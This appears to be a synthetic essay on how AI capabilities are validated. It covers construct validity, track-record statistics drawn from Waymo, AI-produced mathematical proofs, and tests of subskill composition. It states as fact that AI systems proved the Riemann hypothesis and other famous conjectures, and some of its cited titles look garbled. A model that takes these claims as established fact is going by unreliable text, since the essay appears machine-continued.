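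The second step is to build a test for each task. An item for sequence continuation might ask for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13. The items should represent the whole range of such problems, including ones without numbers, such as "Monday, Wednesday, Friday". Two teams that build sequence tests independently should get scores that correlate strongly. If a firm wants to use reasoning scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, someone should check that the scores predict success at that task. Evaluators can borrow ideas from established intelligence tests, but they can't safely reuse the questions, because the questions may be in the models' training data.

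In the third step, the evaluator combines the task scores into a weighted average and checks whether it correlates with other abilities as the network predicts. The weights should come from the theory, but in many benchmarks they depend on the number of questions on each subject. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead*, point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average therefore gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry, though there is no obvious reason to think law is a better indicator of general intelligence.

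Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did a large check of this kind, though without a theory like Cattell–Horn–Carroll to start from. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said they measured, and set aside eight benchmarks whose scores were unreliable or bunched together. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't.

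Desai and colleagues also predicted models' individual answers on each pair of benchmarks, using either one ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark. Separate abilities raised the AUROC by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, but by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, where they ought to help more. The method can detect a difference when there is one, since the gain was 0.062 for pairs in which one benchmark rewards refusing harmful requests and the other penalises refusing harmless ones.

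Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues also found a possible case of construct-irrelevant variance in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched those on reasoning benchmarks better than those on other bias benchmarks.

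### When the scores conflict with the network

Freiesleben's fourth step is to resolve conflicts between the scores and the network. One example is the result for reasoning and knowledge, since most people would expect some models to be better at one than the other. The reasoning benchmarks may be flawed, perhaps because their questions depend on facts that some models don't know. The network may incorrectly separate reasoning from knowledge in language models. Or the 53 models chosen may differ mainly in size, which could make two abilities look like one.

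Cronbach and Meehl list the same three possible explanations for any failed prediction: the test is bad, the theory is wrong, or the study was badly designed. The failure alone can't show which explanation is right, because the prediction depended on the test, the theory and the study design all being sound. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

Other evidence can help decide whether the test or the theory is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl would blame the test if the theory had already succeeded in many different settings, and the theory if the test had the better record. Freiesleben thinks that evaluators of language models should usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. There is also some reason to suspect the choice of models here. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability,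 and reasoning and knowledge did vary separately in the profiles that Zhou and colleagues measured. A fairer test would include many small models trained to reason and many large models without that training. But Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024, so a different sample might not change the results much.

Since the network gives the word its meaning, Cronbach and Meehl say that altering the network to fit new observations is "in effect, redefining the construct". Suppose the old network requires reasoning scores to be independent of knowledge scores and the new one doesn't. A benchmark that failed as a test of reasoning could now pass, and the models that do well on it would then count as good reasoners without any change in their behaviour.

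People with different networks can also agree on all the results and still disagree about the claim. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it doesn't. A regulator who puts "can reason" into a rule should therefore state which network the rule relies on and record any revisions to it, much as supporters of the protocol view would state a pass mark and record changes to it.

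A relation can be added to the network without changing the word's meaning. Cronbach and Meehl describe learning more about a construct as filling in its network. If evaluators discovered that reasoning scores also predict success at finding software bugs, it would be natural to say they had learned something about reasoning. The boundary between learning about reasoning and redefining the word is vague, but giving up a relation that people had treated as central is clearly closer to redefinition.

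A researcher who is free to revise the theory may be tempted to rescue a favourite test by adjusting the theory each time the test fails. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* names revision after the fact as one of three common habits that weaken the evidence for psychological tests. Cronbach and Meehl's safeguard was to check any revised network on fresh data before publishing it. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists use networks to assess validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and the validity of many popular measures is unknown. AI researchers have less excuse for skipping the check on fresh data, because new models appear often and are easy to test.

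### Correlation without a cause

Borsboom and colleagues object that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Sühr and colleagues show why with an imaginary benchmark called IntelliBench. Its designers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. But if those benchmarks don't measure intelligence, correlating with them is evidence against IntelliBench. Scores on all of them might reflect how much computing went into training each model.

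Freiesleben answers that if a real ability causes the scores, it should produce systematic correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least a necessary condition. If there is no such cause, he thinks the fit still partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology. This second claim is weaker than the first, because training compute would also produce systematic correlations, and a network that contained only positive correlations could fit compute as well as it fits intelligence.

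A better reply is that a network can include the effects of interventions as well as correlations. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching as a way to check a test of intellectual ability. If coaching improves both the pupil's test score and their schoolwork, the test responds to something that matters, but if it improves only the score, the test has poor validity. Evaluators can run a similar check on a model by training it on one set of syllogisms and then testing it on other reasoning tasks and on spelling. If reasoning is a broad ability, a gain from better reasoning should carry over to the other reasoning tasks but not to spelling. Sühr and colleagues themselves stress that such experiments are much easier on models than on people.

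Such experiments would move the network closer to an explanation, though they wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to find a single thing inside the model that deserves the name "reasoning". *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues that psychologists should replace nomological networks with theories judged by how well they explain. A network that predicts what happens when researchers change a model is a step towards such a theory.

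### Networks and tests built for people

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes human cognition, and language models' abilities may group together differently. Freiesleben accepts this but still recommends starting with the human theory. The theory has a lot of evidence behind it. Also, people who hear that a model can "reason" will assume that the word means roughly what it means for a person, so a definition that starts from human psychology is less likely to mislead them.

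Freiesleben also expects that researchers may have to revise the network for models. Each revision would make the word fit models better but would move it further from what the public understands by it. It is probably best to keep the human network fixed as a standard of comparison. If the tests are sound and a model's scores don't fit the human network, evaluators can report that "reasoning" in the human sense describes the model poorly.

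The network predicts that reasoning and working memory correlate across models, so results would conflict with it only if models' ranking on one ability were unrelated to their ranking on the other. Freiesleben thinks there would be a conflict if a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest. But every model could be strong at reasoning and weak at working memory while the best reasoners still had the best working memory.

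Sühr and colleagues go further and want evaluators to stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI systems. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Before comparing people and models on a trait, they require evidence of measurement invariance. This means that two test takers with the same level of the trait have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In a simple model, the answer to question *i* is

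*Xᵢ* = *αᵢ* + *λᵢξ* + *εᵢ*

where *ξ* is the level of the trait, *αᵢ* is a constant and *εᵢ* is noise. The loading, *λᵢ*, is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Invariance requires the loadings to be the same for people and models.

One example is a personality questionnaire item that asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Agreement is a sign of open-mindedness. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. The squared loading is the share of the variation in answers that open-mindedness accounts for, which was 36% for the people and about 6% for GPT-4.

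This is a useful warning, but it is weak evidence about capabilities. The study compares 470 different people with 100 runs of one model, and there is no reason to expect one person's answers to vary from day to day the way answers vary between people. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 questions because GPT-4 answered them identically every time. Finally, a personality item may fail to transfer even if a syllogism would transfer.

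They propose finding the dimensions along which AI systems really differ, giving these dimensions their own names and building tests for them. This is partly compatible with the network account, since they recommend networks for the new constructs too. They also say that a claim about a trait with a clear human counterpart has to fit the network for humans. And Freiesleben doesn't want to give models human tests unchanged. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to begin with human words or new ones.

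A new word has the advantage that people don't bring the wrong associations to it. Suppose evaluators found that models differ mostly in how well they follow a long list of instructions, and gave this ability a technical name. A firm could learn what the name meant from the tasks that the scores predicted. But a regulator who wanted to know whether the models could reason would need someone to explain how the new ability relates to reasoning, which would require a network containing both words.

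## What past successes show about future ones

Suppose the invoice model totals 300 invoices without a mistake. The bookkeeper may decide that this track record replaces a definition of "can total invoices". Her partner objects that the 300 successes are evidence only about similar invoices, and that someone still has to decide which invoices are similar. They can agree about the statistics, which apply once that is decided.

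### The arithmetic of an unbroken record

Assume that the model has the same chance *f* of failing on every invoice and that failures are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* were 1%, a run of 300 would happen only about 4.9% of the time, so such a run is good evidence of a lower failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the run would have exactly a 5% chance:

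*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this bound is close to 3/*n*, so 300 successes support a failure rate below about 1%. The 95% means that the method gives a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this model fails on fewer than 1% of invoices. That chance would also depend on how plausible different failure rates were before the test.

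The bookkeeper needs a model that is right at least 97% of the time, and 99 straight successes would support that. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Supporting a failure rate ten times lower takes an unbroken run about ten times as long, so this method is practical for establishing ordinary reliability but very slow for ruling out rare disasters.

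### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applies this to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To support the claim that their rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time of the study.

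That is the easiest standard because it assumes a perfect record. The table gives the miles needed for it and for two harder standards, all at 95% confidence.

| What the miles should establish | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
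| A rate lower than people's, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before releasing them. Ten years later, the cars have a substantial record in actual service. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five parts of the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer, and 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury.

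Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number over that distance is about 7.8, only 13% of the human figure. Waymo needed far fewer than 11 billion miles because serious injuries are more common than deaths and because the difference was much larger than 20%. The record is close to 275 million miles long, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. Waymo publishes no separate death rate because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

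The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This matters because the human rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. None of its cities gets much snow, and according to Quartz (2026), its cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

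*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing cars in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo's weighting partly corrects for this. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles also made a stricter comparison, with people driving recent models. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter still, but nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive.

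### Which cases count as similar

The cases in a record can be grouped by similarity in many ways. Suppose that 290 of the bookkeeper's 300 invoices were printed and ten were handwritten. If she treats them all as alike, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If she treats handwritten invoices as different, the bound for printed ones hardly changes, but the bound for handwritten ones is 26%, because ten successes are very weak evidence. A low bound from a broad group may not apply to the next invoice, but a narrower group that fits it better contains fewer cases.

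Waymo's safety record also varies by situation. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer in rear-end collisions. The overall figure of 82% is accurate for the mix of situations the cars have met, but it would be a poor forecast for a route with few intersections and a lot of stop-and-go traffic.

Freiesleben and Zezulka require a benchmark to use a random sample, and random sampling matters for a track record too. If all 300 invoices came from one supplier and used one template, they might provide little more evidence than a single trial about how the system will handle another supplier's invoice.

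Sometimes a developer can test whether a record extends to new cases. Waymo (2026) reports that in its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a city with its own road layouts and traffic patterns, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is close to the result elsewhere. The Atlanta result is better evidence about the next similar city than another 5.4 million miles in Phoenix would have been, but it is weak evidence about a city with snow.

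### Selected tasks and missing failures

People usually hand over the tasks they expect a system to do well, so its record may overstate how well it would do on the rest. Suppose a model gets 99% of easy invoices right and 60% of hard ones, and a bookkeeper gives it 95 easy invoices for every five hard ones. It will get about 97% right. Encouraged by this, she gives it all the remaining invoices, half of which are hard. The same model will get only about 80% of this second group right. Prunty and colleagues make a similar point about estimating which jobs AI could do from how people use it now. Such estimates are backward-looking because they cover only the tasks people have already chosen to give it.

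A record can also leave out failures. If the bookkeeper's checks catch only half of the model's errors, 300 invoices without a known error are evidence that the failure rate is below about 2%, not 1%. Driverless cars have an unusually complete record because American regulators require their operators to report even minor crashes. Human drivers fail to report about 32% of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this when it compares its cars with human drivers on all injury crashes, but not on serious ones, so the comparison of serious crashes probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

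Mathematics shows how much unreported failures can matter. In June, Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist (someone who studies how hard problems are for computers), complained in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that for every AI proof there were hundreds of problems on which people had tried AI without progress. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from one model, many of them solutions to famous open problems. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, using roughly three hours of computing on each.

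The success rate was therefore about 9%, which is extraordinary for problems that had occupied whole research communities for years, but far from a guarantee that the model will solve any particular one. Someone might expect the model to solve the next problem after hearing only about the 372 successes, or dismiss it after hearing only about the 3,600 failures.

### Human help and new versions

Many records reflect the performance of both a system and the people who help it. In 2016, nearly all driverless test cars carried trained operators who were ready to take over. After an operator intervened, developers had to estimate whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so part of the record was guesswork. Waymo's current figures include only miles with nobody at the wheel. Its cars can still request information from remote staff in unusual situations, so the record is good evidence of how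 the cars perform with that support, but not of what they would do if the connection failed. The bookkeeper should likewise find out whether anyone at the vendor corrects difficult invoices before she sees the totals.

If the vendor replaces the model, the bookkeeper has, strictly speaking, no record for the new one. The old record is still useful because successive versions often behave alike, but an update can introduce a fault that the old version didn't have. One rough compromise is to count each old success as a fraction of a new one. If she counts it as a tenth, 300 old successes are worth 30 new ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Another 70 successes with the new version would bring it down to 3%. The fraction is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, which she can't work out from the old version's record.

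Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because dividing them by version would leave too few for each. The pooled data are suitable for estimating how its service has affected road safety so far. To decide whether a new release is safe enough, the company uses a separate process that includes simulation and other tests.

An older version's failures are just as unreliable a guide to what a new version can do. Prunty and colleagues warn that any estimate tied to current models may be out of date at the next release. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls that in January 2026 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in complexity theory, to take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released a proof that October, along with other results.

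### How people generalise from what they see

Few people work out confidence bounds before they rely on an AI system. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people instead judge a model from the answers they have seen. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

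For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. When they did, they followed consistent patterns, and a small language model could learn to predict which pairs would change their minds. Vafa and colleagues then used these patterns to simulate which questions people would hand over to various models. Larger models did better when the penalty for mistakes was small, but when it was large, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a few good answers made people overconfident about where else the models would succeed.

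An example from the study shows how a better model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. When the user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, they give it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, it gets a third of them wrong.

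The models in that study are now old, so its ranking of them is out of date. A more recent study tested how people's estimates of an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed at a different level for each task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

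Within each task, they learned from the results at about half the rate given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Suppose someone starts with an estimated 50% chance of success and holds that estimate as firmly as if it came from ten earlier trials. Ten straight successes should raise it to 75%, but at half the rate it would reach only about 63%. People can therefore give too little weight to results on the current task while still relying on results from a different one.

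Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because good results on one task can be evidence about another if both depend on the same abilities. The researchers set the accuracies in this experiment themselves, so there was no shared ability to discover, but the participants couldn't have known that. How much users should infer from one task about another depends on how similar the tasks are for the system, but people tend to judge this by how similar the tasks are for people.

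### One record, two predictions about P versus NP

Experts looking at the same record can also disagree about which cases are alike. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone could check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that no fast method exists (P ≠ NP), but they disagree about when to expect a proof.

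By late November 2026, AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wrote that researchers had considered proving VP ≠ VNP a "warmup" for proving P ≠ NP since the 1970s, but that nobody knew when that proof might come.

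A day later, Aaronson was more confident. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". OpenAI had now settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which required proving that no method can beat a certain speed, and he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Fortnow accepts the same results. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he called the new proof the year's most important in his field so far, but argued that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computers. For example, a fast randomised test can tell whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero, while the matching question for simple logical circuits is as hard as any problem in NP. A technique that rules out every small algebraic circuit may therefore be useless for ruling out every fast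 algorithm. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), he repeated that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

Aaronson groups P ≠ NP with other long-standing problems that require ruling out every efficient method, and AI has recently solved several of those. Fortnow groups it with problems that require ruling out every efficient method on a fully general computer, and he thinks nobody has a promising approach to those. The 9% success rate can't be used to tell which grouping is right, because it would apply to P ≠ NP only if that problem resembled the average one on OpenAI's list. Aaronson himself noted in October that P ≠ NP was missing from the results, "surely not for lack of trying".

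There is some evidence against Fortnow's forecast. In June he cited a "huge chasm" between the problems that AI had solved and the Clay Millennium problems, which include P versus NP and the Riemann hypothesis. AI has since crossed that chasm, though for a problem other than P versus NP. A reader named Patrick objected to the December post, arguing that AI may soon do centuries' worth of research in months, which would make "in my lifetime" a very long time. He added that the proof of the Kepler conjecture had to rule out every possible way of packing spheres, which might once have looked hopeless too.

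But Fortnow had already argued in his June post that nobody knows how to reason about all fast algorithms at once, so he didn't invent this main argument to explain away the later results. He also named easier problems of the same kind in that post, such as proving that no algorithm solves SAT, a standard NP problem, in quadratic time, and told readers they would fail at those too. An AI proof of one of them would be much stronger evidence against him than another algebraic result, because it would be a success within his own comparison class.

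### Whether a record can replace a definition

The bookkeeper is largely right about her own case. If her invoices keep coming from the same suppliers, the model stays the same and someone checks a random sample, she can predict its success rate without settling what "can total invoices" means. But her partner is right about new kinds of invoices. To decide whether a handwritten invoice resembles a printed one, she needs some idea of what makes invoices hard for the model. Counting successes can test that idea but can't replace it. Aaronson and Fortnow similarly need a view of what makes a proof hard to find.

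A record of past successes is less useful when people already agree about what a system will do. One passenger may say that Waymo's cars can drive, while another reserves "can drive" for a system that handles snow and unmapped roads without remote staff. If they make the same predictions about every trip, another 271 million miles on the same streets would give neither a reason to change their mind.

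The word "mathematics" is also open to interpretation. Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from AI. Someone who thinks doing mathematics includes explaining a proof to other mathematicians could accept all 372 results and still say the model does only part of the job. More proofs written in the same way wouldn't change that person's mind, although a clearly written one might.

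## Whether testing the parts of a task settles the whole

The bookkeeper can look for what makes invoices hard for the model by breaking the job into parts. The model has to read the figures on a page, work out which are charges, and add those up. If handwriting affects only the reading, she can test the reading on its own and rely on what she already knows about the other two steps.

Subskill tests check the narrower skills that a larger task seems to require. They are usually easy to score, since anyone can see whether a model has read a handwritten 7 correctly, while checking an invoice total means adding up the whole invoice. They also help to locate failures. A wrong total could come from a misread digit, a discount counted as a charge or a slip in the addition, and each fault needs a different remedy. If the claim is as vague as "the model can reason", a list of subskills gives people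 something definite to check.

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, divide language models' abilities into 14 domains and 91 subskills. They arrange the domains in three layers, placing a domain lower if people develop it earlier or if other domains seem to build on it.

| Layer | Domains |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception, attention, memory |
| Constructed | Literal meaning, meaning in context, reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) |
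| Integrative | Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), social reasoning, planning and decision-making, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning |

A list like this can show what a broad word leaves out. Fang and colleagues had language models label each of 15,934 research papers with the subskills it covered. Of the 722 papers directly about attention, 99.3% dealt with picking out relevant information and only 21.9% with staying focused over time. So someone who hears that a model has good "attention" should ask which of these the researchers tested.

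The scheme comes from research on people, and Fang and colleagues don't claim that language models are organised in the same way. The domains overlap, and nobody has yet validated the proposed links between them. Fang and colleagues also describe "ability inversion", in which a model does well on tasks that people find advanced but is unreliable at basic ones such as counting. Where that happens, a good score in a higher layer doesn't guarantee good performance in the layers below it.

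### What the parts predict

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the model will complete the task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To complete it 95% of the time, the model would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

A score of 36% on the whole task would therefore be unsurprising. A composition failure is a score lower than the parts predict, such as 15% on this task.

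*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on AI agents and concludes that competence at subskills doesn't reliably lead to success on whole tasks. One example is TravelPlanner, a benchmark where only 0.6% of GPT-4's travel plans met every constraint, although it did far better on single constraints. But the low score alone doesn't show that GPT-4 had trouble combining constraints, because a model that meets each of ten independent constraints 60% of the time will meet all ten only about 0.6% of the time.

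The calculation also depends heavily on the steps failing independently. A model that fails each of 20 steps 5% of the time could complete anywhere from 0% of tasks, if every mistake falls on a different task, to 95%, if the mistakes all fall on the same 5% of tasks. A good experiment therefore has to record which steps the model gets right on each task.

A model can also do better than predicted by catching its own errors. If it repairs four out of five mistakes before they do any harm, its effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and its success rate for the whole task rises to about 82%.

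### Two easy steps

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that combine a common-sense choice with one piece of arithmetic. One question describes a garage containing 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and asks how many items will go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical items must be stored there. The answer is 5. Each model also answered the two steps separately. One question asked which items go into the cabinet, and the other named them and asked how many there were.

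The researchers defined the gap as the share of questions where a model got both separate steps right, minus the share of whole questions it got right. This measure doesn't assume that success on one step is independent of success on the other, because it counts pairs of answers to the same item. They ran the same comparison on two older benchmarks, Bamboogle, which links two facts, and MultiArith, which links two pieces of arithmetic.

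| Test | Both steps right separately | Whole question right |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCoMa, average of 16 models | 80% | 51% |
| AgentCoMa, people | 79% | 83% |
| Bamboogle, same 16 models | 53% | 52% |
| MultiArith, same 16 models | 98% | 97% |

On AgentCoMa, the models therefore fell 29 points short of what their answers to the separate steps predicted. The people showed no shortfall, but different people answered the steps and the whole questions, which may have lowered the measured rate of getting both steps right. This can't have hidden much of a gap, because the people got 84.4% of the common-sense steps right and so couldn't have got both steps right more often than that.

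On the other two benchmarks, the models could often combine two steps of the same kind. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that models treat questions mixing common sense with arithmetic as pure arithmetic because such questions are rare in training data. They found some support for this in two small models, which used many of the same artificial neurons for the whole questions as for the arithmetic steps, but few of those they used for the common-sense steps.

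Distraction partly explains the gap for weaker models. When the researchers added the irrelevant numbers to the common-sense step, Llama 3.1 8B's score on that step dropped from 81% to 63%. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B dropped only from 94% to 92%, but it still got just 73% of the whole questions right, compared with 90% for both steps separately.

One of Llama 3.3 70B's mistakes shows that a model can fail to apply a skill in a whole task even when it has just demonstrated that skill on a part. The question was how many medals a user had earned for sports events with at least 20 active athletes. When asked only which events qualified, the model correctly left out basketball, since two teams have ten players between them. When given the whole question, it assumed that a session might include several matches and counted four medals for basketball.

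Success on the listed parts therefore doesn't guarantee success on the whole. A defender of subskill tests could reply that the list was incomplete. The separate question requires only a choice, while the whole question requires the model to plan two steps and keep its first answer fixed during the second. We could test this as a third subskill, but people will usually discover that such a part is missing from the list only by testing the whole.

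### Checking that the model knows the facts

A model may answer a separate question about a fact correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. To guard against this, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, counted a whole question only if the model answered consistently and correctly about each fact across several wordings and also answered each sub-question correctly by itself. The facts were dates of historical events, and the whole questions asked models to compare or rank the events.

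Three small models reliably recalled between 88% and 90% of the facts, but they failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the two-fact questions that passed both checks. These samples are small. Qwen3-8B's 0% comes from 17 questions, so the formula for zero failures puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 16%. That is still far below 47%, so models that recall facts about equally well can differ a good deal in how well they combine them.

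Longer questions were harder. With eight facts, every model with enough data failed at least 75% of the time. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each fact right within the longer question, it would miss at least one of the eight only 34% of the time, so occasionally forgetting a date can't easily explain the result. The type of question also mattered. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of questions about which events came after a given event, and 92.9% of those that asked for a full ranking.

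The background conditions also affected the results. Under the standard prompt, models had to explain their reasoning in one to four sentences. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, it corrected 70% to 75% of its failures, including 13 of 18 on questions with four facts. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 apparent failures and attributed 28% of them to scoring or formatting. The claim "This model often fails to combine facts in four sentences" is therefore closer to the evidence than "This model can't combine facts," which is too strong.

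### Supplying some of the answers

Researchers can also give a model the answers to some steps and see whether it completes the rest. An, Kadhe and colleagues did this in *STaD* (2026) with questions such as how much Janet earns each day from the eggs she doesn't use. A person would add up the eggs she uses, subtract the total from the number laid, and multiply by the price. If a model failed, the researchers gave it the first result, then the first two, and so on until it succeeded or only the last step was left.

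Testing models with help on the earlier steps of a task can reveal differences between models with similar overall scores. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B scored 31.8% and 32.5% on a benchmark of calculations with dates and times. On one common type of scheduling question, however, Qwen failed 23% of the time whatever help it received, while Granite did so only 8% of the time. A firm could therefore improve Granite's results more than Qwen's by supplying the earlier steps.

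But a rescue doesn't prove a composition failure. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 80% of the time, it will complete all five 33% of the time. Supplying two of the answers raises this to 51% because the model has only three steps left to get right. An and colleagues argue that some skills look sound in isolation but become bottlenecks in context. One of their examples is arithmetic with durations, on which the six models scored between 42% and 71% when it was tested separately. At those rates, we would expect frequent failures in longer questions anyway.

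Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, ran a more controlled experiment on models that handle images and video as well as text. They divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and drew a graph of which depended on which. They then tested each dependent step under three conditions, in which the prompt gave no answers, correct answers, or wrong answers to the earlier steps (the prerequisites). The table shows the average results for 12 models under the first two conditions.

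| Type of step | No answers supplied | Correct answers supplied | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

When the models are given correct prerequisites, cognitive steps rise from last place to second, so many of the failures began earlier. Failure on a whole task therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the skill the task is named for. A developer who saw only the first column of scores might wrongly conclude that the models were worst at reasoning and train them more in it.

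Hu and colleagues also measured how much each prerequisite mattered. Their score for this is the share of failures that disappears when the model receives one correct answer:

(success with the answer − success without it) / (1 − success without it)

In one six-step task, supplying the answer to the second step raised success on the final step from 27% to 65%, eliminating about 52% of the failures. But when models attempted the steps separately, they did worst on the fifth. Across the benchmark, supplying the single most useful answer gave 84% of the benefit of supplying them all, and that answer was rarely the one for the lowest-scoring step. Fixing the weakest subskill first may therefore improve performance on the whole task very little.

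Giving the models wrong answers to prerequisite questions made all 12 worse at perception and spatial steps, as one would expect, but ten did better on cognitive steps than they did with no answers. Even a wrong answer indicates which questions to consider, and this may have helped the models organise the task. If so, correct answers probably help partly for the same reason. The researchers also drew boxes or paths on the image for some of the correct answers, but not for the wrong ones. The 54% figure may therefore overstate the share of cognitive errors that came from mistakes in earlier steps.

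### Training on parts and training on wholes

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model on the parts of a task with training it on whole tasks. The researchers trained some copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations, such as inserting the number 4 into a short list, and others on sequences in which each operation was applied to the list produced by the previous one. Both groups had the same number of training steps.

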